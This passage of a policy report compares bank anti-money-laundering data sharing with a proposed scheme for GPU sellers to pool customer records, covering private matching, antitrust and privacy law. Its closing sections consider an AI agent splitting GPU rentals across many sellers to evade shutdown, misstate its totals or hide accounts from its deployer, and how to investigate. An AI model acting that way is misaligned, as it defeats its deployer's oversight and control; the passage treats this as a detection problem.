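Other countries have made different choices about when sharing can start and how much data goes into a common pool.

| System | Is sharing voluntary? | What triggers it? | Are data pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 314(b) | Yes | An institution's own suspicion | No, unless an association keeps a shared database |
| Singapore, COSMIC | Yes when it opened | A customer shows enough warning signs from a set list | Only the cases that banks share |
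| UK, 2023 law | Yes | Another firm's request, or a decision to restrict or drop a customer | Not in direct sharing, though a third party can run a database |
| EU partnerships, from July 2027 | Yes | A customer is high-risk, or a bank needs more information to tell | Possibly, but only for those customers |
| Dutch joint monitoring (TMNL) | Yes, for the banks | Nothing in particular | Yes, business customers' payments |

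COSMIC is a platform that Singapore's central bank launched with six large banks in April 2024. It initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank needs stronger warning signs to send information without being asked than to request it. It can also put a customer on a watchlist to alert the other banks. Because the central bank runs the platform, it can see patterns in the shared cases.

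The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act protects firms from claims that they breached a customer's confidence, but they must still follow data-protection law. The Act covers economic crime in general, including fraud, so British banks don't need FinCEN's argument about proceeds.

Partnerships in the EU will come with more supervision under its new anti-money-laundering regulation. Banks must assess the risks to customers' privacy and notify their supervisors before they start sharing information. A bank also can't drop a customer based on another member's information without assessing it for itself.

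Five Dutch banks took sharing furthest when they founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020 to combine their payment records and look for patterns that none of them could see alone. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) describes a central store of encrypted data that revealed sensitive information only when a suspicion arose. The Dutch privacy regulator objected to the mass monitoring of bank customers, and the EU then settled on rules that allow sharing only for riskier customers. The banks began to wind down TMNL in 2024.

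Of these systems, only TMNL could have discovered a pattern consisting entirely of ordinary payments, because it collected records before anyone was suspicious. This also made it hard to defend, since most of the businesses whose payments it examined had presumably done nothing wrong. Requiring some sign of risk first would have excluded nearly all of those businesses' records, but also those of any launderer careful enough to look normal everywhere.

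### Tests of pooled monitoring

The best-known test of pooling is Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Researchers created artificial payment records with laundering schemes hidden in them. According to the bank's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries.

The project compared three situations (Bank for International Settlements, 2023). In the first, each institution looked only at its own records. The second combined records within a country, and the third combined them across borders. The researchers used machine learning and analyzed the network of payments between accounts, then tested techniques that protect the underlying data.

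*Project Aurora* (2025) found that pooled monitoring detected up to three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80%. As a hypothetical example, suppose banks working separately find 10 schemes and raise 1,000 false alarms. In the best case, pooling would result in 30 schemes found and 200 false alarms, raising the share of correct alarms from 1% to 13%.

Those are the maximum gains over today's approach, in which banks work alone and mostly use fixed rules. Some of the improvement could come from better software that each bank could install by itself, rather than from pooling.

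Project Hertha, a later test by the same organization and the Bank of England, had more modest results. It used artificial records of 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. One set of detection software used the records of a payment system, which carries transfers between all the banks but holds less information about each customer. The banks' own software used more detailed records, but only of their own accounts. Each set of software flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

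*Project Hertha* reports that the payment system found 39% of the illicit accounts by itself and the banks found 44%. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they caught 12% more illicit accounts, which would bring them to about 49%. About 1% of accounts were illicit. If that held for the whole data set, the banks would catch about 8,900 of 18,000 illicit accounts instead of 7,900, and wrongly flag about 9,100 honest ones instead of 10,100. False alarms would fall by around 9%, much less than Aurora's 80%.

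In Hertha, detection accuracy doubled for some schemes that used many accounts at different banks, which smurfing closely resembles. The combined approach was also 26% better at spotting types of scheme that the software hadn't seen before. But the software worked far better when the researchers trained it on confirmed past cases, and it needed the banks to keep reporting whether flagged accounts had been illicit. Without that feedback, a pool of records would be much less useful.

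Institutions may not have to hand over their raw data to get these benefits. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) tested a way for them to search together for laundering groups by exchanging compressed fingerprints of their records. On two artificial data sets, this approach did about as well as a method that had all the records in one place.

All of these tests used artificial data, because banks can't publish real transactions and often never learn which suspicions were correct. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) warns that such data don't reproduce missing records, mistaken labels or criminals who adapt. Adaptation probably matters most, since launderers who knew about a pool could use more names or avoid it. The Bank for International Settlements has itself concluded that Aurora needs real-world trials, and in July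 2025 it was still inviting case studies for them.

### Too many reports, and closed accounts

Suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* quotes a senior Treasury official who doesn't want banks to overwhelm the system with "noise". Sharing can add to the noise because Bank B may report the cleaning company mainly because Bank A asked about it. Joint reports would reduce the duplication when both banks report the same company.

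FinCEN responds to complaints about the volume of reports by saying that investigators use them. About 12% of the criminal investigations that the US tax agency opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing in FinCEN's database, usually a suspicious activity report. In a survey, 91% of users said they had learned something new from the data, though FinCEN admits that low response rates may limit the results' usefulness. This is decent evidence that the reports have some value, but it doesn't show how much sharing between banks improves them. Of 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's awards that year, 14 had used Section 314(a), but FinCEN gives no such number for Section 314(b).

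Wrongly closed accounts are a more serious problem for the people affected. According to JD Supra's article, banks were expected to drop customers they had repeatedly reported, and some customers may have lost access to banking as a result. Section 314(b) could spread such a mistake, because a bank may share its decision to close an account and other banks may consider this when deciding whether to accept the customer. None of them has to tell the customer why. Every bank could turn away an honest business with unusual cash income because one bank wrongly suspected it.

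Defenders can answer that fuller information also clears people, as with the cleaning company's car wash. Both effects are plausible, and FinCEN's annual figures don't measure either. Singapore and the EU at least expect a bank to make its own assessment before it drops a customer.

### How little money is recovered

The anti-money-laundering system as a whole recovers very little criminal money. The Bank for International Settlements estimates that criminals launder $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year and that authorities seize less than 1% of it. It estimates compliance costs at $274 billion, at least five times the value of the seizures. *Project Hertha* cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit funds. The totals are guesses about hidden activity, and the seizure figures don't count any crimes that the rules deter.

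The low recovery rate doesn't show whether more sharing would help, because it would be just as low if sharing had been tried widely and failed. Supporters of sharing see the low rate as a reason to share more, since most monitoring still happens inside single institutions, and they may be right.

Speed seems to help recover stolen money. When victims report certain online frauds, such as a fake email that redirects a company's payment, FinCEN can alert its counterparts in other countries through its Rapid Response Program. In fiscal 2025, those counterparts froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million that victims reported to the program, and returned $95.5 million of it during the year. These victims had already noticed the theft and knew where the money had first gone, so nobody had to detect the crime by combining records that each looked normal.

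## What a similar arrangement among compute sellers would need

When Congress passed Section 314(b), US law already required banks to identify their customers. It also defined structuring as a crime, which gave banks a shared idea of what was suspicious. Banks also had an agency, FinCEN, to receive their reports. Section 314(b) added a safe harbor that protected banks when they shared information with each other.

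Compute sellers have very little of this. The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but the government apparently never finalized it. The November 2026 export rule requires some foreign data center operators to find out who owns their customers. No law defines which patterns of GPU rentals are suspicious, and no agency collects reports of them from sellers. A safe harbor alone wouldn't help much, because sellers would be comparing customer names that nobody had verified.

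Egan and Heim proposed some of the missing parts in 2023. Cloud companies would verify a customer's directors and beneficial owners, ask what the compute is for and look into anyone the customer sublets to. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Egan and Heim also recommended that providers share information to catch any developer that divides a project among several of them, once the government had published guidance on antitrust law.

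Egan and Heim would start full checks at about the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of that threshold. They expected most customers to be either far below or well above the threshold. All 64 accounts in the opening example are far below it. Egan and Heim also mention lighter checks for every customer, which would matter more for a buyer like this.

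Sellers might ignore even a legal duty if nobody enforced it. Egan and Heim write that regulators didn't enforce the bank reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### A possible design

Egan and Heim don't explain how the sharing itself would work. The table sketches one possibility, adapted from Section 314(b), with illustrative time limits.

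| Part | Possible rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any company that bills customers for GPU time, verifies their owners and accepts audits | Resellers and marketplaces know customers that the machines' owners don't |
| What triggers an inquiry | Evidence that a customer is hiding its identity or misstating its total | Many honest customers grow quickly |
| What sellers share | Verified owner, type of chip, chip-hours, dates and monthly growth | These are enough to calculate a total without prices, code or data |
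| How long they keep it | Six months, or five years if a reviewer confirms that the customer misled sellers | Growth takes time to show, but most customers have done nothing wrong |
| How a customer can object | Notice within 30 days, a copy of the records and an independent review | Sellers will sometimes link the wrong accounts |

The trigger is the hardest part to adapt, because splitting GPU purchases generally isn't an offense. Sellers could get around this by requiring customers, by contract, to state their total across all sellers when asked. A startup with 512 GPUs would answer 512. If the buyer in the opening example told every seller that it had only 8, the pooled records would show that this was false, and nobody would have to decide whether 512 GPUs was too many. Sellers should ignore small differences, because customers make honest mistakes.

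The record for one of the buyer's accounts might list an owner's identification number, 5,760 H100 chip-hours, the dates November 1 to 30, and growth of 0%. Adding up the records for all 64 accounts gives 368,640 chip-hours, or 512 GPUs running all month. Resellers would also have to name the company whose machines they used, so that nobody counted the same hours twice.

If the rule covered every account, it would include students who rent one GPU for an afternoon. Exempting accounts with fewer than 8 GPUs would be a mistake, since the buyer could rent 7 from each of 74 sellers. Exempting accounts that use less than 100 GPU-hours a month would be safer, because the buyer would need about 3,700 such accounts. The cryptocurrency miners ran far more accounts than that, but a seller that verified account owners would be much harder to fool.

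Six months of records would show eightfold growth by a buyer that doubled its purchases every two months, but only 1.4-fold growth by one that doubled them every year. Keeping records longer would reveal more slow-growing buyers, but it would also mean holding more data about everyone else.

Customers would be told about these flags, unlike a bank's suspicious activity reports, so a flagged GPU renter could close its accounts and copy its model elsewhere. Telling customers still seems worth the risk in most cases, because asking them is usually the quickest way to find out that a link is wrong. A seller also shouldn't drop a customer just because another seller flagged it.

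### Three forms of sharing

| Form | How it works | Would it find the buyer in the opening example? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | A suspicious seller asks other sellers about one customer | Probably not | Somebody has to become suspicious first |
| Central register | Every seller sends its records to one organization, which adds them up | Yes, if the accounts have the same verified owner | One organization holds sensitive data about everyone |
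| Private matching | Sellers compare encoded lists and learn only which customers they share | Yes, if the sellers recorded the owner in the same way | It misses a customer whose identifiers differ |

Inquiries would be the cheapest to start and would affect the fewest customers. They could catch a careless buyer, such as one that uses the same card under two company names, but probably not a careful one.

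A central register wouldn't depend on a seller suspecting a customer first. With a million accounts and one record per account per month, it would receive 12 million records a year, just over half the number of currency reports that US financial institutions file, so the amount of data is manageable. The bigger problem, as for the Dutch banks, is that the register would collect records about everyone.

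### How private matching works

Egan and Heim suggest that sellers could use private set intersection, a way for organizations to find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

Suppose sellers A, B and C share one customer and have recorded the same registration number for it. They could find the match like this:

1. The sellers agree on a public formula that turns each registration number into another number. The shared customer's becomes 10.
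2. Each seller chooses a secret number. A chooses 3, B chooses 5 and C chooses 7.
3. Each seller raises every entry on its own list to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. For the shared customer, A calculates 10³ = 1,000, which leaves 11.
4. Each seller sends its encoded list to the other two in turn, and they do the same with their own secret numbers.
5. The sellers compare the finished lists.

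| Whose list | After the owner encodes it | After the next seller | After the last seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (then B, then C) | 11 | 5 | 17 |
| B (then C, then A) | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| C (then A, then B) | 14 | 7 | 17 |

The shared customer ends up as 17 on every list, because the order of the powers doesn't affect the result. If the sellers keep each list in its original order, each can tell which of its own customers became 17. A customer of only one seller produces a code that appears on only one list, and the other sellers can't turn it back into a name. A real system would use much larger numbers, since anyone could break this one by trying every power.

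The secret numbers are necessary. If sellers exchanged only the results of the public formula, any of them could run every registration number in a company register through it and identify the others' customers by comparing the results.

The three sellers can also add up the customer's GPUs without telling each other how many each rents out. A picks a random number, say 417, adds its own 8 and sends 425 to B. B adds 8 and sends 433 to C, which adds 8 and returns 441 to A. A subtracts 417 and announces a total of 24. B's figure stays private unless A and C work together to find it.

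Suppose the customer rents from C through a subsidiary with a different registration number, which the formula turns into 6. After all three steps C's entry becomes 12, and nothing connects it to the 17 on the other lists. If the sellers matched names instead of registration numbers, even "Ltd" and "Limited" would give unrelated codes. A person comparing the names would notice the similarity, but the codes hide it.

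Private matching therefore depends on the same identity checks as a register. Matching on beneficial owners would help link purchases made through subsidiaries, but sellers would need a precise rule for which owners to record. FinCEN's definition, which Egan and Heim quote, includes anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. A company could have several such owners, and if two sellers each recorded a different one, they would find no match. Sellers could also run the procedure on card numbers and device identifiers, which might catch a buyer who used different names but the same card or device.

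Egan and Heim also hoped that a new federal requirement for companies to report their owners would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US from that requirement, so a seller would have to do most of the work of identifying owners itself.

A dishonest seller could add companies that aren't its customers to its list to learn whether its competitors serve them, so auditors would need to check lists against real accounts. The sellers could test the whole system by having a cooperating company open accounts at 20 sellers under several names, then counting how many of those accounts the matching connects. Unlike a test on artificial data, this would show how well the method works with real identity checks, and it wouldn't expose any unsuspecting customer.

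### Competition law

Companies that know each other's customers can use the information to divide up the market or keep prices high. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. The statement didn't extend this reassurance to information about prices, output, costs or customers, so sharing a list of customers and their chip-hours is clearly riskier than sharing threat information.

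Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent federal appeals court rulings on pricing software. In both, the result depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A compute register would also pool such information, but it should be much easier to defend because it wouldn't recommend prices. It would be safer if sellers received only a warning about their own customer, with no names or figures from competitors. Private matching has an advantage here because it reveals less.

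Sellers could ask the Justice Department for guidance or Congress for an exemption. Guidance would tell them how the department intended to enforce existing law, but as Mondaq notes, states and private companies could still sue. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has compared regulation combined with an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. That concern applies to GPU sellers too, because Amazon could afford expensive identity checks more easily than a small neocloud could.

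The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. That delay would matter much less for a register meant to run for years, so requesting a review looks like a sensible first step for sellers.

### Privacy and communications law

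The US Stored Communications Act limits what companies can disclose if they offer computer storage or processing to the public, and it probably covers many GPU clouds. Such a company generally can't volunteer customer records to the government, except in cases such as emergencies or when the customer consents. It can usually give those records to another company if they don't include the contents of communications. An industry group could therefore set up a register more easily than the government could, since the government would probably need a law requiring sellers to report. Sellers may also have promised their customers more confidentiality than the act requires.

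The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about people but not about companies. It mostly wouldn't cover a company's chip-hours, but it would cover the name and birth date of the company's owner, and a freelancer's whole account. Sellers would need a lawful reason to share such personal details and would normally have to tell the people concerned. Private matching reduces how much sellers share, though an encoded identifier may still count as personal data.

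### The cybersecurity precedent

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest US precedent in technology for a statutory safe harbor. Congress passed it 20 months after the 2014 statement because some companies still hesitated to share information about cyber threats. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the act's antitrust exemption along with privacy protections, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, protection of attorney-client privilege, and priority over state laws. A safe harbor for compute sellers would need a similar list, because protection from one kind of lawsuit won't reassure a company that expects another.

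The act also authorizes companies to monitor their own networks despite any other law, and protects them from liability for doing so, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). WilmerHale reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures with companies in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. This shows that sharing can grow quickly under such a law, although these items went from the government to companies and the count doesn't measure how useful they were.

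GPU sellers can't simply rely on the 2015 act. It covers signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them, but a customer that pays for 8 GPUs at each of 64 sellers isn't attacking anyone's network.

The act has also lapsed twice since it was due to expire in September 2025, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) recounts. Congress has kept reviving it with short extensions because Senator Rand Paul wants changes to protect free speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the current end date as December 11, 2026. The House's annual defense bill would extend the act through 2035, but a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version of the bill failed in July. Sellers that built a permanent register under such a law could still be holding their competitors' data after the protection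 expired.

### Sharing among AI laboratories

AI companies have already begun to share information about customers who copy their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify copying and had not discussed how to counter it.

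Compute sellers could use some of the same clues. Just Security cites a think tank's list of information worth sharing, which includes account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. Hashed prompts are codes that let companies compare users' questions without revealing them. GPU sellers would have no equivalent of prompts.

The AI companies also have a much stronger motive to cooperate than GPU sellers do. They can lose customers to copying, while a GPU seller that discovers a buyer is splitting its purchases may lose that buyer. The Forum has no startups or small companies as members, but a buyer splitting its purchases would use small sellers.

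The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would reduce the antitrust risk. It would give a defense to any two or more "non-Federal entities" that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks, so compute sellers could use it. The risks include concealed AI development by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by entities they control, if it significantly threatens national security. They also include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it or shut it down.

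Two sellers with evidence that an agent was renting GPUs to escape its deployer's control could probably use this defense. Sellers that matched their full customer lists every month would have a weaker case, because they would have to prove they shared the information exclusively to address one of the listed risks, and most customers would pose none. The bill also doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information. It covers only antitrust law, so a customer could still sue over a breach of confidentiality.

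The Just Security article strongly supports the bill, but the people who wrote it had worked on an earlier version of the proposal, so they have a reason to stress how much antitrust law deters sharing. Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already permits legitimate work on safety. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in the year, but no such exemption seems to have become law.

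### Objections to sharing

Customers could reasonably see a register as surveillance, since almost all of them would have done nothing wrong and their usage might reveal a secret project at a newspaper or a political group. Leaving out code and data would reduce this harm but not remove it. Private matching is easier to defend than a register that covers everybody, because sellers already hold these records and matching would reveal only the customers they share. A mandatory register seems hard to justify today, because there is no well-documented case of anyone hiding growth by splitting GPU rentals.

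The reports could also leak trade secrets, a particular worry because some large clouds develop AI models that compete with their customers'. A rival could infer from a sudden rise in a startup's chip-hours that a new model is coming. To limit this, sellers could report a range instead of an exact number. If each account reported "8 to 15 GPUs", the buyer's 64 accounts would add up to between 512 and 960, which is still precise enough to show a very large total. Delaying the reports by a month or two would also help, but it would slow detection.

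Small sellers would find the work expensive. A company with a dozen 8-GPU servers would earn about $2.3 million a year if it rented out every H100 all the time at October's transaction price. Hiring one compliance employee at, for example, $100,000 a year would take more than 4% of that. Egan and Heim avoid this problem by concentrating on the largest providers, but exempting small sellers would leave many sellers available to a buyer who splits its purchases. A shared identity service, of the kind that hosts on a decentralized network could use, would probably work better. Most sellers could then report usage automatically from their billing software.

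Customers could also move to sellers that don't take part. This would hurt the first sellers to join, so a voluntary scheme might be hard to start. But moving would make it harder for a buyer to stay hidden. If 44 of the 64 sellers joined, the buyer would have to rent about 26 GPUs from each of the other 20, and those sellers would see its growth. Heim and colleagues think that oversight of compute providers depends on many countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever the rules are loosest. Egan and Heim would begin with diplomacy and threaten to withhold US chips only if needed.

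Decentralized networks are harder to include because there may be no company to sign an agreement. A register could copy public leases, such as Akash's, without anyone's permission, but it would lack the renters' names. The gap is small now, since all of Akash had fewer than 512 GPUs in June. It could grow if private sellers became stricter and customers were willing to pay for anonymity.

### Tracking chips or payments instead

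| Source | What it can add up | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' pooled records | One owner's chips at many sellers | Sellers that don't take part |
| Chip tracking | Active chips at many sites | The customer's identity |
| Payment records | One payer's spending at many sellers | The number and type of chips |

Chip tracking could help check sellers' reports, and Nvidia's software already has some of the features it would need. The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted a news report that the act would probably become part of the Senate's defense bill. Location checks are useful against smuggling, but they wouldn't reveal a buyer who splits purchases across sellers, because a rented chip stays in the same data center when its customer changes.

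Payment records look more promising. In the opening example, each seller would charge about $15,800 a month at October's price for an H100. If the buyer paid all 64 from one bank account, the bank would see about $1 million a month going to compute companies, even if the sellers shared no information. Some buyers would use different names with the sellers but forget to hide the total from their bank.

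A bank would still have trouble interpreting the payments. A transfer to Amazon could be for GPUs, storage or office supplies, and a transfer to a reseller might not look like a compute purchase. A buyer could also use several banks, and those banks couldn't share information under Section 314(b) just because a customer was renting a lot of GPUs. Stablecoin payments are often public, but the buyer could spread them over many wallets. Payments therefore work better as a reason to start an inquiry than as a measure of how much compute a buyer has.

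### What to do when the buyer is an AI agent

Suppose a match shows that one owner has 64 accounts with 512 GPUs, and that an AI agent opened all the accounts. This shows that the agent bought a lot of compute, but not why. It could be serving paying customers, following a badly written instruction or trying to avoid being shut down.

Egan and Heim briefly consider an AI model that spreads like a computer worm by acquiring more compute. They want providers to make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. After a match, the sellers should therefore first find the person or company legally responsible for the accounts and ask for the agent's task, its spending limits and a list of every account it uses. If nobody comes forward, the sellers would have good reason to refuse further purchases.

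| What the deployer's records contain | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 accounts, and a similar rise in customers | Ordinary growth | Close the inquiry |
| All 64 accounts, although sellers heard a much lower total | The deployer misled the sellers, or let the agent do so | Ask for a correction, and report any broken rule |
| Only some of the accounts | The agent, or someone using its credentials, bought compute without the deployer's knowledge | Stop new spending, preserve the logs and find out what every copy is doing |

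Unknown accounts are the most worrying result, but they don't prove that the agent wants power. It may only have divided its work among helpers that each kept to a spending limit. The logs should help investigators distinguish this from deliberate concealment. They could look for the instruction that led to the first new account, and check whether the agent gave sellers false information or left the accounts out of its reports to the deployer.

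Heim and colleagues list disabling an uncontrollable AI system as one of the powers compute providers might have. But shutting down all 64 accounts at once could hurt people who rely on the service and destroy evidence about what the copies were doing. Unless there is an immediate danger, it would be better for the deployer to cut the agent back to its stated limit while the sellers watch for new accounts.

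If the agent responded by opening more accounts under other names, that would be strong evidence that it was evading control, whatever its ultimate goal. If it kept to the limit, the deployer could be somewhat less worried, but the agent might have noticed the inquiry and decided to wait, so the deployer would have to keep comparing its own records with the sellers' for months.
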